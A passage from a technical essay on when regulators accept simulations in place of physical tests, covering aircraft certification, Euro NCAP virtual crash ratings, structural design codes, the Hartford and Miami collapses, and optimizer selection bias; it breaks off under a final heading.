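EASA decides case by case whether to accept a simulation in place of a test, and the FAA negotiates the use of seat models with each manufacturer. Their current positions are therefore clearer from general guidance than from individual decisions. In 2024 the FAA updated its seat circular and issued new flutter guidance, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes*.

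Garcia's 2026 account describes where EASA is becoming more flexible. The aircraft maker Aura Aero used a method new to the agency to measure damping from several minutes of vibration caused by natural turbulence. Garcia cautions that such methods may be too imprecise for large airplanes. She also thinks the most detailed airflow simulations require too much computation for routine flutter work, and lists AI surrogate models under future developments.

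Neither version of 25.307 distinguishes between a part that an engineer drew and one that an optimizer generated, so both parts have to meet the same condition.

### How much testing could analysis replace?

Gregg expects analysis to eventually replace about half of the conditions that manufacturers now test in flight. Safarian thinks engineers can learn "a lot more" from a good validated analysis than from a test. That is plausible, since a model gives stresses everywhere, not only where engineers put instruments. But he expects that testing will always be necessary.

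Juan Alonso, the Stanford professor, supports certification by analysis, but he told Button that for many flight conditions nobody knows how large the model's error is. Near the stall, he said, the usual airflow methods can differ from more detailed ones by 10 to 15 percent in maximum lift. Stall speed varies with the inverse square root of maximum lift, so overestimating lift by that much makes the predicted stall speed about 5 to 7 percent too low. A V2 set 13 percent above the predicted stall speed would then be only about 5 to 8 percent above the actual stall speed.

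Alonso would like simulations to show with at least 99.9999 percent certainty that an aircraft meets its safety thresholds. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure, more than any test program could run. His other standard, that a simulation should be as good as the flight test it replaces, is more realistic and close to what 25.21 already requires.

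Willem Doeland of EASA told Button that the need for tests grows as a design moves further from what the agency knows. This need also limits the savings, because a manufacturer has to pay for validation tests before it can skip others. A seat maker can spread that cost over many versions of one seat. A company that uses an optimizer to generate a completely new shape each time would have to pay for much of the validation again.

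## How virtual crash tests are accepted in car safety ratings

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. Since January 2026, part of each rating has come from crashes that the carmaker only simulates. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) sets the same thresholds for every carmaker, whereas the FAA negotiates the use of a seat model with each manufacturer. Version 1.0.2 of the protocol, from December 2025, appears to be the latest, although Euro NCAP revised its related rules for frontal and side crashes in July 2026.

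Euro NCAP introduced the simulations to cover more kinds of people and crashes. Carmakers design belts and airbags mainly for a mid-sized man because the law requires no more, according to Ellway, Sandner and colleagues in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Crashing a whole car for every combination of body size and speed would cost too much.

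Simulated results can earn a car at most 13 of the 100 points for crash protection. Five are for frontal crashes and eight are for far-side crashes, in which the car is hit on the side away from the driver. This limits how much a bad model can distort a rating.

### The six steps

The first step is to qualify the computer model of the crash dummy. Frontal simulations use models of the Hybrid III dummy in three sizes, representing a small woman, an average man and a large man. Under Euro NCAP's *Hybrid III Model Qualification Procedure* (2026), each model must pass simulated versions of the physical dummy's laboratory checks. Engineers then compare its neck, chest and knee responses with reference curves. Finally, they simulate the whole dummy on two kinds of test sled, each at a low and a high severity. A carmaker can use any model that qualifies.

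In the second step, the carmaker freezes its model of the car and submits its predictions. It may calibrate the model beforehand with material, component and sled tests. Once the procedure starts, it must use the same materials, airbags, belts, contact settings and solver version in every simulation. It may change only what defines each crash, such as the dummy's position, the crash pulse (the car's deceleration over time) and when the airbag fires. Euro NCAP must receive the results at least two weeks before the physical tests. If it accepts the data, it issues a reference number, which must be visible on the sled in every video.

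The third step is to run two physical sled tests. For frontal crashes, engineers mount a bare body shell with its front seats, belts, airbags and dashboard on a sled and reproduce the crash pulse. The shell does not crumple, as Klug, Ressi and colleagues explain in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, so the comparison tests the model of the seats and restraints, not of the car's structure. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) sets these cases:

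| Case | Speed | Driver | Front passenger | Sled test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation 1 | 50 km/h | Average man | Large man | Yes |
| Validation 2 | 56 km/h | Large man | Small woman | Yes |
| Robustness 1 | 35 km/h | Average man | Small woman | No |
| Robustness 2 | 35 km/h | Small woman | Average man | No |
| Robustness 3 | 56 km/h | Small woman | Large man | No |

In the fourth step, a Euro NCAP server compares the predictions with the results of the two tests. Euro NCAP needs only the outputs, so the carmaker can keep the model secret.

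The fifth step applies only if the comparison fails. The carmaker then has to show that the conditions in the laboratory differed from those in the simulation. Euro NCAP may let the carmaker repeat the two validation simulations with the measured crash pulse and the actual positions of the dummy, seat and belt, but with no other changes. Such a difference arose in one pilot test, where the belt lay farther out on the small female dummy than in the simulation. The laboratory could not reproduce the simulated position because of how the belt naturally settled on the chest.

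In the last step, Euro NCAP scores the untested cases using the predictions filed in the second step. If the model fails validation, the car can earn points only from the two sled tests and loses the five points available for frontal simulations.

### Checks on the calculation

Euro NCAP also checks each simulation for signs of numerical problems. To save time, crash solvers evaluate the stress in many elements at only one point each. Such an element can distort into a zigzag pattern that produces no stress at that point, so the solver adds artificial forces to resist it. The energy these forces absorb, called hourglass energy, must stay below 10 percent of the peak internal energy, both for the whole model and for each dummy. If it were higher, the artificial forces could noticeably affect the result.

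The second check concerns added mass. A crash solver calculates a crash in tiny time steps, and the smallest, stiffest elements determine how short these must be. Analysts can use longer steps if they add artificial mass to those elements, but heavier parts also move differently in a crash. The added mass has to stay below 5 percent of the model's total, or 2.5 percent if the carmaker models the driver and passenger separately. Euro NCAP monitors how much mass is added to the dummy but sets no limit for it.

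The dummy's hip point must also move less than 10 millimeters vertically in the first 5 milliseconds. A larger movement suggests that the dummy started out overlapping the seat and that the solver pushed it out.

These checks catch obvious faults with little effort, but they are much weaker than the mesh studies described earlier. Even when a simulation has little hourglass energy and little added mass, its results can change considerably on a finer mesh.

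### Comparing the curves

A crash sensor produces a curve over time, so comparing only the peaks would miss differences in timing. A simulated head acceleration can have the same peak as the measured one but reach it 20 milliseconds late because the airbag model inflates too slowly. Euro NCAP therefore uses ISO/TS 18571, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (*Road vehicles*, 2024), which rates the match between a measured and a simulated curve on a scale from 0 to 1.

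The rating combines four components, corridor, phase, magnitude and slope, according to Altair's software documentation *iso18571*. The corridor component measures how closely the simulated curve stays within a band around the measured one. Phase compares the timing of the two curves, magnitude their size, and slope how steeply they rise and fall.

Many sensors measure along three axes. Euro NCAP combines the three scores by weighting each axis according to its peak in the physical test:

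S_sensor = w_x S_x + w_y S_y + w_z S_z

where w_x is the peak along x divided by the sum of all three peaks, and so on. Suppose the head's acceleration peaks at 60 g forward, 10 g sideways and 30 g vertically, so the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the three curves score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, the sensor scores 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.15, or 0.59. The sideways curve matches badly but hardly matters, because there is little sideways motion in a frontal crash.

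For frontal crashes, Euro NCAP requires a score above 0.5 from the sensors that measure the acceleration of the head, chest, pelvis and sled, the compression of the chest, and the force in the shoulder belt. It only monitors the other sensors.

Klug and colleagues say that choosing such thresholds was among the hardest parts of developing the procedure. The thresholds had to be high enough for people to trust the results but low enough for carmakers to meet with reasonable effort, given the scatter between tests and the limits of the dummy models. A threshold of 0.5 therefore partly reflects what current models can achieve, and a model scoring 0.5 may not be accurate enough for distinguishing a good restraint from a mediocre one.

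### Comparing the injury measures

The second comparison concerns the numbers that determine the score, such as chest compression and the head injury criterion. Euro NCAP divides each by its limit to get a ratio r, and then requires

dAC = |r_test − r_sim| < 30%

for every measure whose r_test is at least 50 percent. In frontal crashes, the limit is the value at which the car gets no points for that measure.

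Suppose chest compression reaches 60 percent of its limit in a physical test and 42 percent in the simulation. The model passes because the difference is 18 percent of the limit, but its prediction is 30 percent lower than the measurement. For the average man at 50 km/h, the limit is 42 millimeters, so the test measured 25.2 millimeters and the model predicted 17.6. Euro NCAP gives full marks for this measure below 20 millimeters and 80 percent of the marks at 25.2. If the validated model made the same error in an untested case, the car could therefore get full marks that it would not have received in a physical test.

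The error can be larger near the limit. If the test measured 42 millimeters of chest compression, the car would score zero for that measure. A model that predicted 30 millimeters would still pass, because the difference is 29 percent of the limit, and its prediction would earn 40 percent of the marks.

For the head injury criterion, 30 percent of Euro NCAP's limit of 700 is 210 units, about twice the error the FAA allows in models of aircraft seats. The comparison is rough because the two organizations calculate the criterion over different time windows. Euro NCAP also uses the simulated value as it is, without the FAA's allowance for scatter between tests.

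Euro NCAP is stricter when a carmaker predicts the results of a full-scale crash. The rating can use the prediction only if it differs from the measurement by no more than a quarter of a color band, the range of values that earns the same share of the marks. For the chest of the small female dummy in the 35 km/h crash, that is about 1.3 millimeters. In the sled test at 56 km/h, the model of the same dummy is allowed an error of up to 12.6 millimeters. Euro NCAP can impose the stricter tolerance more easily because it can use the measured value if the prediction misses.

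The 50 percent condition creates another gap. If a car protects its occupants well in both sled tests, most of the ratios may be below 0.5, and the accuracy of those injury predictions does not affect whether the model passes. The curve scores still apply, but the tests provide little evidence of whether the model can predict an injury measure close to its limit.

### The frontal pilots

Before the frontal procedure took effect, Klug and colleagues tried it on a small SUV with a combustion engine and a medium-to-large electric SUV. Sled laboratories in Germany and the Netherlands physically tested all five cases, including the three that carmakers now only simulate. The laboratories also repeated some of the small SUV's tests, with the same dummies and with others of the same type, to see how much the measurements varied. Euro NCAP and the European associations of carmakers and suppliers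 paid for the pilots.

Most of the results were encouraging. The acceleration curves scored above 0.6, except those for the passenger's head and chest in the small SUV, which scored above 0.5. The China Automotive Technology and Research Centre ran three more pilots, on two electric SUVs and an electric sedan, and got similar scores. Its simulations had an advantage because they used the crash pulse measured on the sled instead of one supplied beforehand.

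The simulations matched the physical tests less well for the lower legs. The score for the sensor that measures how far the knee slides reached 0.5 in only two configurations. In the small SUV, the simulations greatly overestimated a measure of injury risk at the lower end of the driver's right shin. In the larger SUV, they greatly underestimated the same measure for the passenger's left shin, so no single correction factor could have fixed both. The physical test results also varied. When the laboratories repeated the 56 km/h test with the large man as driver, one shin result exceeded half the limit and the others did not. Klug and colleagues suspected a combination of scatter between tests and flaws in the models of the dummies and the footwell, but could not separate their effects.

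Euro NCAP sensibly left the lower legs out of the virtual assessment, because the simulated results for them were known to be unreliable. But it kept the points for the lower legs, which make up 1.25 of the 5 points for frontal simulations. A car gets these points by default unless a dummy in a physical test exceeds a limit for the shin, so they do not depend on any simulated injury.

The head results deserve more attention than they got. In the small SUV, the largest errors on the driver's side were for the head injury criterion with the small woman driving at 56 km/h. That is Robustness 3, which has no sled test in the current procedure. In the larger SUV, the largest errors were again at 56 km/h, for the small woman and the large man as passengers, and the large man's case is also part of Robustness 3. (Euro NCAP counts the criterion only if the head hits something hard or its acceleration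 exceeds 80 g, so such an error will not always affect the score.)

Between them, the two sled tests cover a small woman, a driver and a speed of 56 km/h, but neither tests a small woman driving at 56 km/h. This is the same kind of gap in the validation domain as in the earlier example of thin brackets at high loads. A small driver sits closer to the steering wheel, and the driver's airbag is different from the passenger's. Euro NCAP's full-scale crash test with a small woman in the driver's seat provides some evidence, but it is run at only 35 km/h.

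### Why known cases invite tuning

Every carmaker knows which two frontal cases the sled tests will cover, so it can concentrate on making its model accurate in those two and pay less attention to the other three. Filing the predictions early shows that the official tests did not influence them, but they may still not be blind, because a carmaker could have run the same sled tests privately months earlier and calibrated its model to match.

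Carmakers also have a commercial reason to tune the car itself for the rating. In an interview reported by Smy in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, said that if carmakers get paid to deliver five stars, they optimize the car for five stars. He called this "the downside of Euro NCAP". He wants to move from single test points to ranges of speeds and configurations, within which Euro NCAP could test whatever it found interesting.

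Random selection has already begun for far-side crashes. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026), the carmaker simulates two main cases, one with the crash pulse of a moving-barrier impact and one with the crash pulse of a pole impact. It also simulates six variations with different impact angles and seat heights. After receiving the results, Euro NCAP randomly picks one main case and one variation for physical tests, always pairing a barrier impact with a pole impact. Each variation appears in exactly one of the six possible pairs.

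If Euro NCAP chooses all six pairs equally often, a model that is wrong in only one variation has a five in six chance of going undetected. Random selection is better at catching a model that is wrong in many variations. It also discourages a carmaker from working on only the cases it expects to face, since it needs a model that is good in all of them to be safe. The check on a variation also covers less than the check on a main case: only head rotation, vehicle body motion, and how far the head travels.

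Euro NCAP takes the far-side score from the simulations, even for the cases it tests physically. Ellway and colleagues say this is meant to be fair to carmakers. Otherwise, some would be scored on a measurement and others on a prediction of the same case, depending on which cases are drawn for physical testing.

Klug and colleagues expect random selection to be used for frontal crashes by 2029. It will probably matter more for these than for far-side crashes, because the frontal score depends on injury measures for several parts of the body, while the far-side score depends mainly on how far the head moves. Random selection would also allow a sled test at 56 km/h with the dummy representing a small woman in the driver's seat.

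### Human body models

A crash dummy is a measuring instrument that only roughly resembles a person, and the difference can matter a lot. In the WorldSID dummy used in side crashes, a small change in arm position can raise the compression of the top rib from about 20 to 40 millimeters, according to Ellway and colleagues. That raises the estimated risk of chest injury from 0 to 50 percent. Carmakers have responded by designing side airbags that lift the dummy's arm out of the way.

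A human body model is a simulation of a person, with bones and soft tissue. It could predict a broken rib directly from the strain in the bone, and analysts could eventually vary its age, sex and build. But it is harder to check than a virtual dummy. If Euro NCAP doubts a simulation with a virtual dummy, it can put the real dummy on a sled. It can't check a human body model this way because nobody can run the same crash with a living person.

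Euro NCAP's *Qualification Procedure for Human Body Models* (2026) requires developers to show that their models can reproduce a long list of old experiments on donated bodies, including blows to the chest, belts tightened across the ribs and complete sled tests. The software averages the bodies' responses and draws ellipses around the average to show how much they varied. Each point on the simulated curve scores 1 if it is within one standard deviation of the average, 0 if it is more than two away, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. For a second score, the software first shifts and stretches the simulated curve to find the best alignment with the average.

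Some of the required scores are very low. For one fast blow to the breastbone, a model needs only 0.10 on the first score but 0.70 on the second. For a medium-speed blow to the abdomen, it needs 0.10 even after alignment. Euro NCAP explains that the thresholds differ partly because of the quality of the old data, but mainly reflect what the best current models can do. It aims to raise them by 2029. Until then, qualification shows that a model is comparable with its competitors but doesn't show that it predicts injuries well.

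Because Euro NCAP cannot repeat the crash physically, it has to make sure that carmakers run the same model that qualified. Euro NCAP's *Certificate of Qualification* (2025) for one average-male model names the exact version of the model and the solver. Each carmaker must repeat a few of the qualification simulations on its own system and get within 0.1 of the original scores. Euro NCAP also plans to use hashes, which are short codes that are calculated from a file and change if anyone alters it. From 2029, it intends to accept only raw output from the solver.

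For now, Euro NCAP uses the results of human body model simulations only for research. The results do not affect the rating, but a carmaker that submits none can earn only half the points for frontal simulations. Euro NCAP plans to start scoring the results in 2029. Its *Human Body Model Simulation for Frontal Impacts* (2026) describes the models as good at predicting how a body moves but not yet a standard tool for predicting chest injuries. The current qualification covers only an average man of about 77 kilograms and 175 centimeters, so the models still do little to help protect the small women whom the new rating is meant to protect better.

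### Ratings and legal approval

A poor rating may hurt a car's sales, but the car can still be sold if it has legal approval, and regulators rely on simulation much less than rating programs do. Euro NCAP's sled tests take place only after the relevant approval processes, so a faulty virtual result can make a car look better than it is but cannot allow the sale of a car that failed a legally required crash test.

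In the European Union, an authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. EU law allows virtual tests in place of physical ones for certain listed requirements, if the manufacturer has validated its model against physical tests and the authority agrees. International rules on the strength of coach bodies, for example, accept a simulated rollover as an alternative to a real one. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own cars and can use simulation as part of their evidence, but the government uses physical tests to check compliance.

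Regulators are considering whether to go further. A United Nations task force on virtual crash testing has studied how Euro NCAP qualifies dummy models, a process summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *H3 Dummies For Virtual Testing*. At its February 2026 meeting, the task force discussed when human body models might be ready and what data are still missing for each body part (GlobalAutoRegs, *EqOP Virtual Crash Testing*, 2026).

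The testing of roadside barriers is closer to that of aircraft seats. Engineers crash real vehicles into a new barrier to see whether it stops or redirects them safely. Once a design has passed, US engineers have used validated simulations to support modest changes, such as different post spacing. A barrier with a completely new shape would need its own crash tests.

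## How buildings and bridges are approved without full-scale tests

A building or bridge is usually a one-off, so engineers can't break it to measure its strength, as a carmaker can with a few cars of a model it makes by the thousand. It is also too big for nearly every laboratory. In September 2010, engineers in San Diego tested a full-size concrete bridge column on a shake table, a platform that moves like the ground in an earthquake. This was the first such test of a column that met the US earthquake rules of the time, as Schoettler, Restrepo and colleagues report in *A Full-Scale, Single-Column Bridge Bent Tested by Shake-Table Excitation* (2012).

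Engineers test the materials and sometimes the joints, but they almost always approve the whole structure by calculation. To make up for not testing the whole structure, they rely on safety factors in design codes, members that bend before they break, spare paths for the load, inspection during construction, and an independent engineer who checks the design.

### Partial safety factors

Aircraft engineers cover most of the uncertainty about strength with a single factor of 1.5. Building and bridge codes use several partial factors, each for a different uncertainty. Every member and joint has to satisfy

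E_d ≤ R_d

where E_d is the design load effect (the force that the increased loads cause in the member) and R_d is the design resistance (the member's strength after a reduction). For a US footbridge this becomes, in simplified form,

1.25 D + 1.75 L ≤ φ R

where D is the force from the bridge's own weight, L is the force from pedestrians, and R is the calculated strength. NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), an accident report discussed below, gives φ as 0.90 for a joint that has to keep two pieces of concrete from sliding past each other. The factor on pedestrians is larger because engineers can predict the weight of concrete better than the size of a crowd.

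Suppose the bridge's weight pushes on such a joint with 1,000 kilonewtons and a crowd adds 200. The left side is then 1,250 + 350 = 1,600, so the joint needs a calculated strength of 1,600 / 0.90 = 1,778 kilonewtons, 48 percent more than the expected force of 1,200. If the failure of one member would bring down the bridge, the code recommends multiplying the left side by at least 1.05, which raises the required strength to at least 1,867 kilonewtons.

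Weight can also make a structure safer, for example by pressing two pieces of concrete together so they can't slide. Multiplying the weight by 1.25 would then make the joint look stronger than it is, so engineers should multiply it by 0.90 instead.

### How committees choose the factors

Committees calibrate the factors by estimating how much real loads and strengths differ from the calculated ones. Haselton, Fry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Response History Analysis for the Design of New Buildings* how they did this for the earthquake rules in the 2016 edition of ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads on buildings. The goal for an ordinary building is at most a 10 percent chance of partial or total collapse in the most severe earthquake the standard considers.

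For a member that could fail suddenly and bring down much of the building, they assumed these spreads:

| Source of uncertainty | Spread |
|---|---|
| Differences between earthquakes | 0.40 |
| Calculating forces with a structural model | 0.20 |
| Averaging over only 11 earthquakes | 0.13 |
| Strength formula compared with test data | 0.30 |
| Using the strength formula beyond its data | 0.10 |
| Construction quality and errors | 0.20 |

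A spread of 0.20 means that about two-thirds of the real values lie within roughly 20 percent of the calculated one. If the sources are independent, the total spread is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.597. If forces and strengths also follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the strength has to exceed the average calculated force by a factor of about

e^(1.28 × 0.597) ≈ 2.1

because 10 percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its middle. The standard rounds this to 2.0. For essential buildings such as hospitals, the goal is a 3 percent chance of collapse and the factor is 3.0.

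Some of these spreads come from decades of tests on beams, columns and walls, and others come from what Haselton and colleagues call the drafters' "collective experience and professional judgment".

### Ductility and spare load paths

The factor of 2.0 applies to brittle failures, such as a concrete column failing in shear. A ductile member, such as a steel beam in bending, yields and keeps carrying load as it bends further. For critical ductile members, the standard limits deformation instead of force. The average calculated deformation must stay below 0.3 times the deformation at which the member could no longer hold up the weight above it.

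Ductility makes an approval less dependent on the model's accuracy. Once a beam yields, the force in it largely stops rising, even if the model underestimated the load, and neighboring members take up the rest if they can carry it. A ductile structure also tends to sag or crack visibly before it falls, which gives inspectors a chance to act.

### A tall building outside the standard rules

Simplified earthquake rules set height limits for many types of structure. A developer who wants to build higher can use performance-based design, in which engineers simulate how that building would respond to an earthquake. The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety (LADBS) approves such a method in its *Alternative Design Procedure for Seismic Analysis and Design of Tall Buildings*, and argues that the method frees designs from "arbitrary restrictions".

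ASCE 7 sets out the simulation in detail. (The steps below follow the 2016 edition. The 2022 edition changed some of the limits.) The building first has to go through an ordinary code analysis. Engineers then make a three-dimensional model in which every part that they expect to yield can yield and lose strength. They select eleven earthquake records, adjust them to the severity expected at the site, and solve the equation of motion for each record in small time steps. In simplified form, it is

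M a + C v + F(u) = −M a_ground

where u, v and a are the displacements, velocities and accelerations of the floors relative to the ground, M is the mass, C is the damping and a_ground is the acceleration of the ground. F is the force with which the structure resists. In an elastic structure F is simply K u, as in the bracket model, but in a building that yields it depends on everything that has happened since the shaking began.

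The engineers average the results over the eleven earthquakes, then check each story's sideways movement and the force or deformation in each member. If a critical column carries an average of 10 meganewtons, its expected strength must be at least 20 meganewtons, or 30 in a hospital.

Engineers also count "unacceptable responses", which include collapses, runs in which the solver finds no solution, and responses far outside the model's valid range, even if they look safe. An ordinary building may have one such response in eleven runs if the engineers scaled the earthquake records without reshaping them, and an essential building may have none.

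Haselton and colleagues describe a disagreement behind this rule. Some held that a few outliers in eleven runs are statistically meaningless, so even five collapses should not disqualify a building. Others answered that five collapses strongly suggest a collapse risk above 10 percent. The rule is closer to the second view, but its drafters accept that even eleven runs without a collapse do not prove that a building meets the goal, so they rely mainly on the limits on individual members.

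### The independent checker

A city employee may not be able to judge such a simulation, so cities turn to outside experts. San José's *Structural Peer Review Guidelines* (2023), for example, require peer review for any structure over 240 feet and for any design that uses this kind of analysis.

LADBS's *Structural / Seismic Peer Review Protocol* (2020) describes a panel that includes a structural engineer and a geotechnical engineer, whom the developer chooses from candidates the city recommends. A university professor with experience in testing joins them if the building has more than 40 stories, an unusual structural system or atypical materials. The developer pays the panel members, but they may not be working with the design team on another project, and they communicate with the team only through the city. The panel has to approve the design criteria, the earthquake records and the final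 design in separate letters. Agreeing on the criteria early makes it harder for a design team to adjust them once it knows the results.

Los Angeles also requires sensors in some of these buildings, under rules set out in LADBS's *Structural Monitoring Equipment in Buildings Designed with Nonlinear Response History Procedure* (2023). If a moderate earthquake strikes, engineers can compare the building's measured movement with the model's predictions, but this check comes only after people have moved in.

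### Finite element design in the Eurocodes

The Eurocodes are Europe's common design standards for structures. Their rules on finite element analysis of steel were spread over several documents until 2025, when the European standards body CEN brought them together in EN 1993-1-14. *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis* (Dunai, Kövesdi and colleagues, 2026) describes the new standard.

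The standard distinguishes two ways of using a model in design. In the first, the model supplies forces or stresses, and engineers put these into the usual strength formulas, so the tests behind the formulas still support the result. In the second, the model calculates the strength directly, accounting for yielding and, where they matter, buckling and the slight crookedness of real members. If nothing else covers the model's uncertainty in this second case, engineers must divide the calculated strength by an extra model factor, γ_FE. With a factor of 1.10, a calculated strength of 1,000 kilonewtons would count as 909 kilonewtons before the usual partial factors are applied.

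Engineers also have to compare a simulation's result with traditional methods. Suppose a traditional formula puts a steel member at 105 percent of its permitted load and a finite element model puts it at 80 percent. The difference exceeds the 15 to 20 percent that the standard treats as large, so the engineers may use the model's result only if they show by verification and validation that the model is appropriate. This check is sensible for a familiar member, but an optimized joint may have no traditional formula to compare with.

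The standard does not approve or prohibit particular software. A draft of it, CEN's *Eurocode 3* (2023), assumes that users are experienced in finite elements and lets each country make its own choices in several clauses on verification and validation. Many countries are moving to the new Eurocodes. The British edition, BSI's *Eurocode 3* (2025), is available, but the older Eurocodes still apply to construction in the UK. European countries will withdraw them on March 30, 2028, according to Ireland's standards authority, NSAI (2026).

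### Computed wind in place of wind tunnels

Wind loads depend heavily on a building's shape. For an unusual tower, engineers usually put a scale model of the building and its neighbors in a wind tunnel and measure the pressures. ASCE 7 has a procedure for these tests but no equivalent one for computed airflow. The first-generation Eurocode on wind lets engineers supplement its formulas with either wind tunnel tests or validated numerical methods.

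The two may differ less in practice than they appear to, because engineers would normally need wind tunnel data on a similar building to validate the computation. Air separates from the sharp corners of most buildings, and the aircraft workshops described earlier found simulations least reliable where air separates from a wing. A reasonable compromise is to simulate the wind on many candidate shapes and test the chosen one in a tunnel.

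### Predicting a concrete column before the test

Bianchi, Sousa and Pinho describe a blind prediction contest that two US earthquake research organizations, PEER and NEES, held for the San Diego column. Teams predicted how the column would fail and several measures of its response before engineers shook it in one direction with six earthquake records. Seismosoft counts 41 entries, and the winner among practicing engineers used its software. That win is weak evidence for the program, since some team had to come closest and others may have used the same program badly.

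Bianchi and colleagues used their own entry to draw lessons about which type of element to use, how finely to divide the column, and which equations to use for concrete and steel. TU Delft in the Netherlands ran another contest on concrete structures, with separate awards for computer models and analytical methods. The organizers concluded that the structures' behavior was hard to predict.

ASCE 7 assumes a spread of 0.60, on a logarithmic scale, for formulas that predict how far a member can deform before it stops supporting the weight above. That is twice the spread it assumes for strength, and it means about one member in three would fall outside the range from 55 to 182 percent of the prediction. For this reason, ASCE 7 limits deformation to 0.3 of the calculated capacity.

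### The Hartford Civic Center roof

At 4:19 a.m. on January 18, 1978, the roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, collapsed under heavy snow and fell 25 meters to the floor. About five thousand basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, measuring 91 by 110 meters. To save money, the engineers departed from usual practice in several ways and relied on a computer analysis to show that the design was safe. The city's investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates, found that some bars at the edge of the top layer were overloaded by 852 percent. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) quotes their report at length.

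The design called for braces every 4.6 meters along the outer bars of the top layer, but the finished roof had them only every 9.1 meters. By Euler's formula, doubling a bar's unbraced length cuts its buckling stress to a quarter. The computer model contained only the main bars, with loads applied only at their joints, so it could not show the problem. ASCE (2020) also blames this simplified model. The roof should have carried at least 6.7 kilopascals, but it fell under about half that. When the weakest bars buckled, their neighbors had to carry more load and buckled too, so the spare load paths did not prevent the collapse.

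(Other investigators disagreed about the trigger. A second firm blamed twisting of the bars, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld that held up the scoreboard.)

Five years before the collapse, an inspection gave warning of the problem. After workers lifted the frame into place, its measured deflection was twice the predicted one. This was a validation test on the real structure, and the model failed it badly, since EASA commonly accepts a difference of 5 percent. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. The construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work, and the city did not require the peer review usual for projects of this size. Lev Zetlin Associates thought a second opinion would probably have exposed the errors.

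### The Florida International University bridge

On March 15, 2018, a 174-foot concrete footbridge under construction in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing six people and injuring ten. It was a truss with a single line of diagonals down the middle, whereas most trusses have a line along each side. If any diagonal failed, the whole span would fall.

The failure began where the northernmost diagonal met the deck. The diagonal pushed outward along the deck, and the joint had to keep it from sliding. NTSB compared several calculations of this sliding force, in kips (thousands of pounds):

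| Calculation | Sliding force |
|---|---|
| Models that the designer used for the joint | Under 1,000 |
| Designer's own model of the completed bridge | About 2,000 |
| Four models by federal highway engineers after the collapse | 1,806 to 1,846 |

The four later models, each built in a different software package, agreed within about 2 percent. One model by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, gave a reasonable result, but FIGG used a lower result to size the joint, and NTSB could not find out why.

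FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength. The weight of the bridge pressed the diagonal onto the deck, which helped the joint resist sliding. The partial factor on this helpful weight was meant to add safety and should have been 0.90, but FIGG used 1.25 and so counted on 39 percent more of the weight than it should have. FIGG also wrongly treated the bridge as having spare load paths. NTSB found that the extra 5 percent for a bridge without them would not have prevented the collapse.

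An independent check should have caught these mistakes. The reviewer, Louis Berger, first offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks, then cut this to $61,000 and seven weeks. It modeled the finished bridge in a different program but did not check the joints or the stages of construction. The state had not qualified the firm to review complex concrete bridges. The NTSB concluded that requiring a qualified reviewer to check all the joints might have prevented the collapse.

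Cracks at the joint were also a visible warning sign. They grew to more than 40 times the 0.4 millimeters that engineers often consider acceptable in reinforced concrete. The designer, the builder, the university and the inspectors all knew about them, but nobody closed the road. The bridge fell just after workers had retightened steel rods in the diagonal to try to stop the damage.

Even the corrected calculations identified the wrong joint as the weakest. They gave the highest ratio of force to strength at the other end of the bridge, where a thicker block of concrete provided strength that the formula omitted.

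### Do code factors cover an optimized form?

Most load factors still apply to an optimized structure, because a crowd weighs the same on any shape of floor. Wind and drifting snow are exceptions. Whether the strength factors still apply is less certain and depends on what the optimizer could change.

Even if an optimizer uses only standard steel sections and joints, for which the codes have tested formulas, it may bring far more members close to their limits at once than a conventional design would. If one fully loaded member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a truss with 50 such members has a nearly 5 percent chance that at least one fails, assuming their strengths vary independently. If the truss has no spare load paths, any one failure could bring it down. A code that checks members one at a time does not automatically account for this combined risk.

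If the optimizer shapes the joints freely, like the branching bracket, and the builder prints them in steel, no tested formula exists for their strength. The calculation behind ASCE 7 includes a spread of only 0.10 for using strength formulas beyond their data. If the true spread for the new joint were 0.50 and the factor stayed the same, the calculated chance of collapse would rise from 10 to about 16 percent. If the model also left out a way of failing, the chance could rise much further. Even with the original spreads, overpredicting strength by a factor of two would raise it to about 45 percent. The 2023 Eurocode draft covers rolled, cold-formed and welded steel members, plates, shells, and welded or bolted joints, but does not list printed ones.

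The Hartford and Miami collapses offer some support for the codes. Both structures had unusual forms, but investigators could show with established engineering methods that they were too weak. Their engineers already had adequate factors but needed to apply them correctly to the braces and joints, which is also where the Sleipner A platform failed. This defense of the codes covers unfamiliar arrangements of familiar parts, but not a printed joint whose strength nobody has measured.

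An optimized roof is too big to test to failure, but its joints are usually small enough. A builder could print several copies of a joint and break them in a laboratory to replace the assumed spread in strength with a measured one. The tests would also show whether the joint bends before it breaks, which determines how much load the rest of the roof can take over if the calculation is wrong.

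## Why choosing the best simulated design biases the prediction

Suppose a company's model predicts bracket strength correctly on average, but each prediction is typically off by 5 percent in either direction. An optimizer uses the model to score 1,000 new brackets, and the company builds the one with the highest predicted strength. That prediction is probably too high, because a bracket can rank first by being strong or by being overestimated, and the winner is usually both. This selection bias arises even if every bracket lies inside the validation domain.

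This bias also arises when the optimizer looks for the lightest bracket that is strong enough. If the model overestimates a bracket's strength, the optimizer can remove more material before the bracket appears too weak, so overestimated brackets tend to be among the lightest.

### How large the bias is

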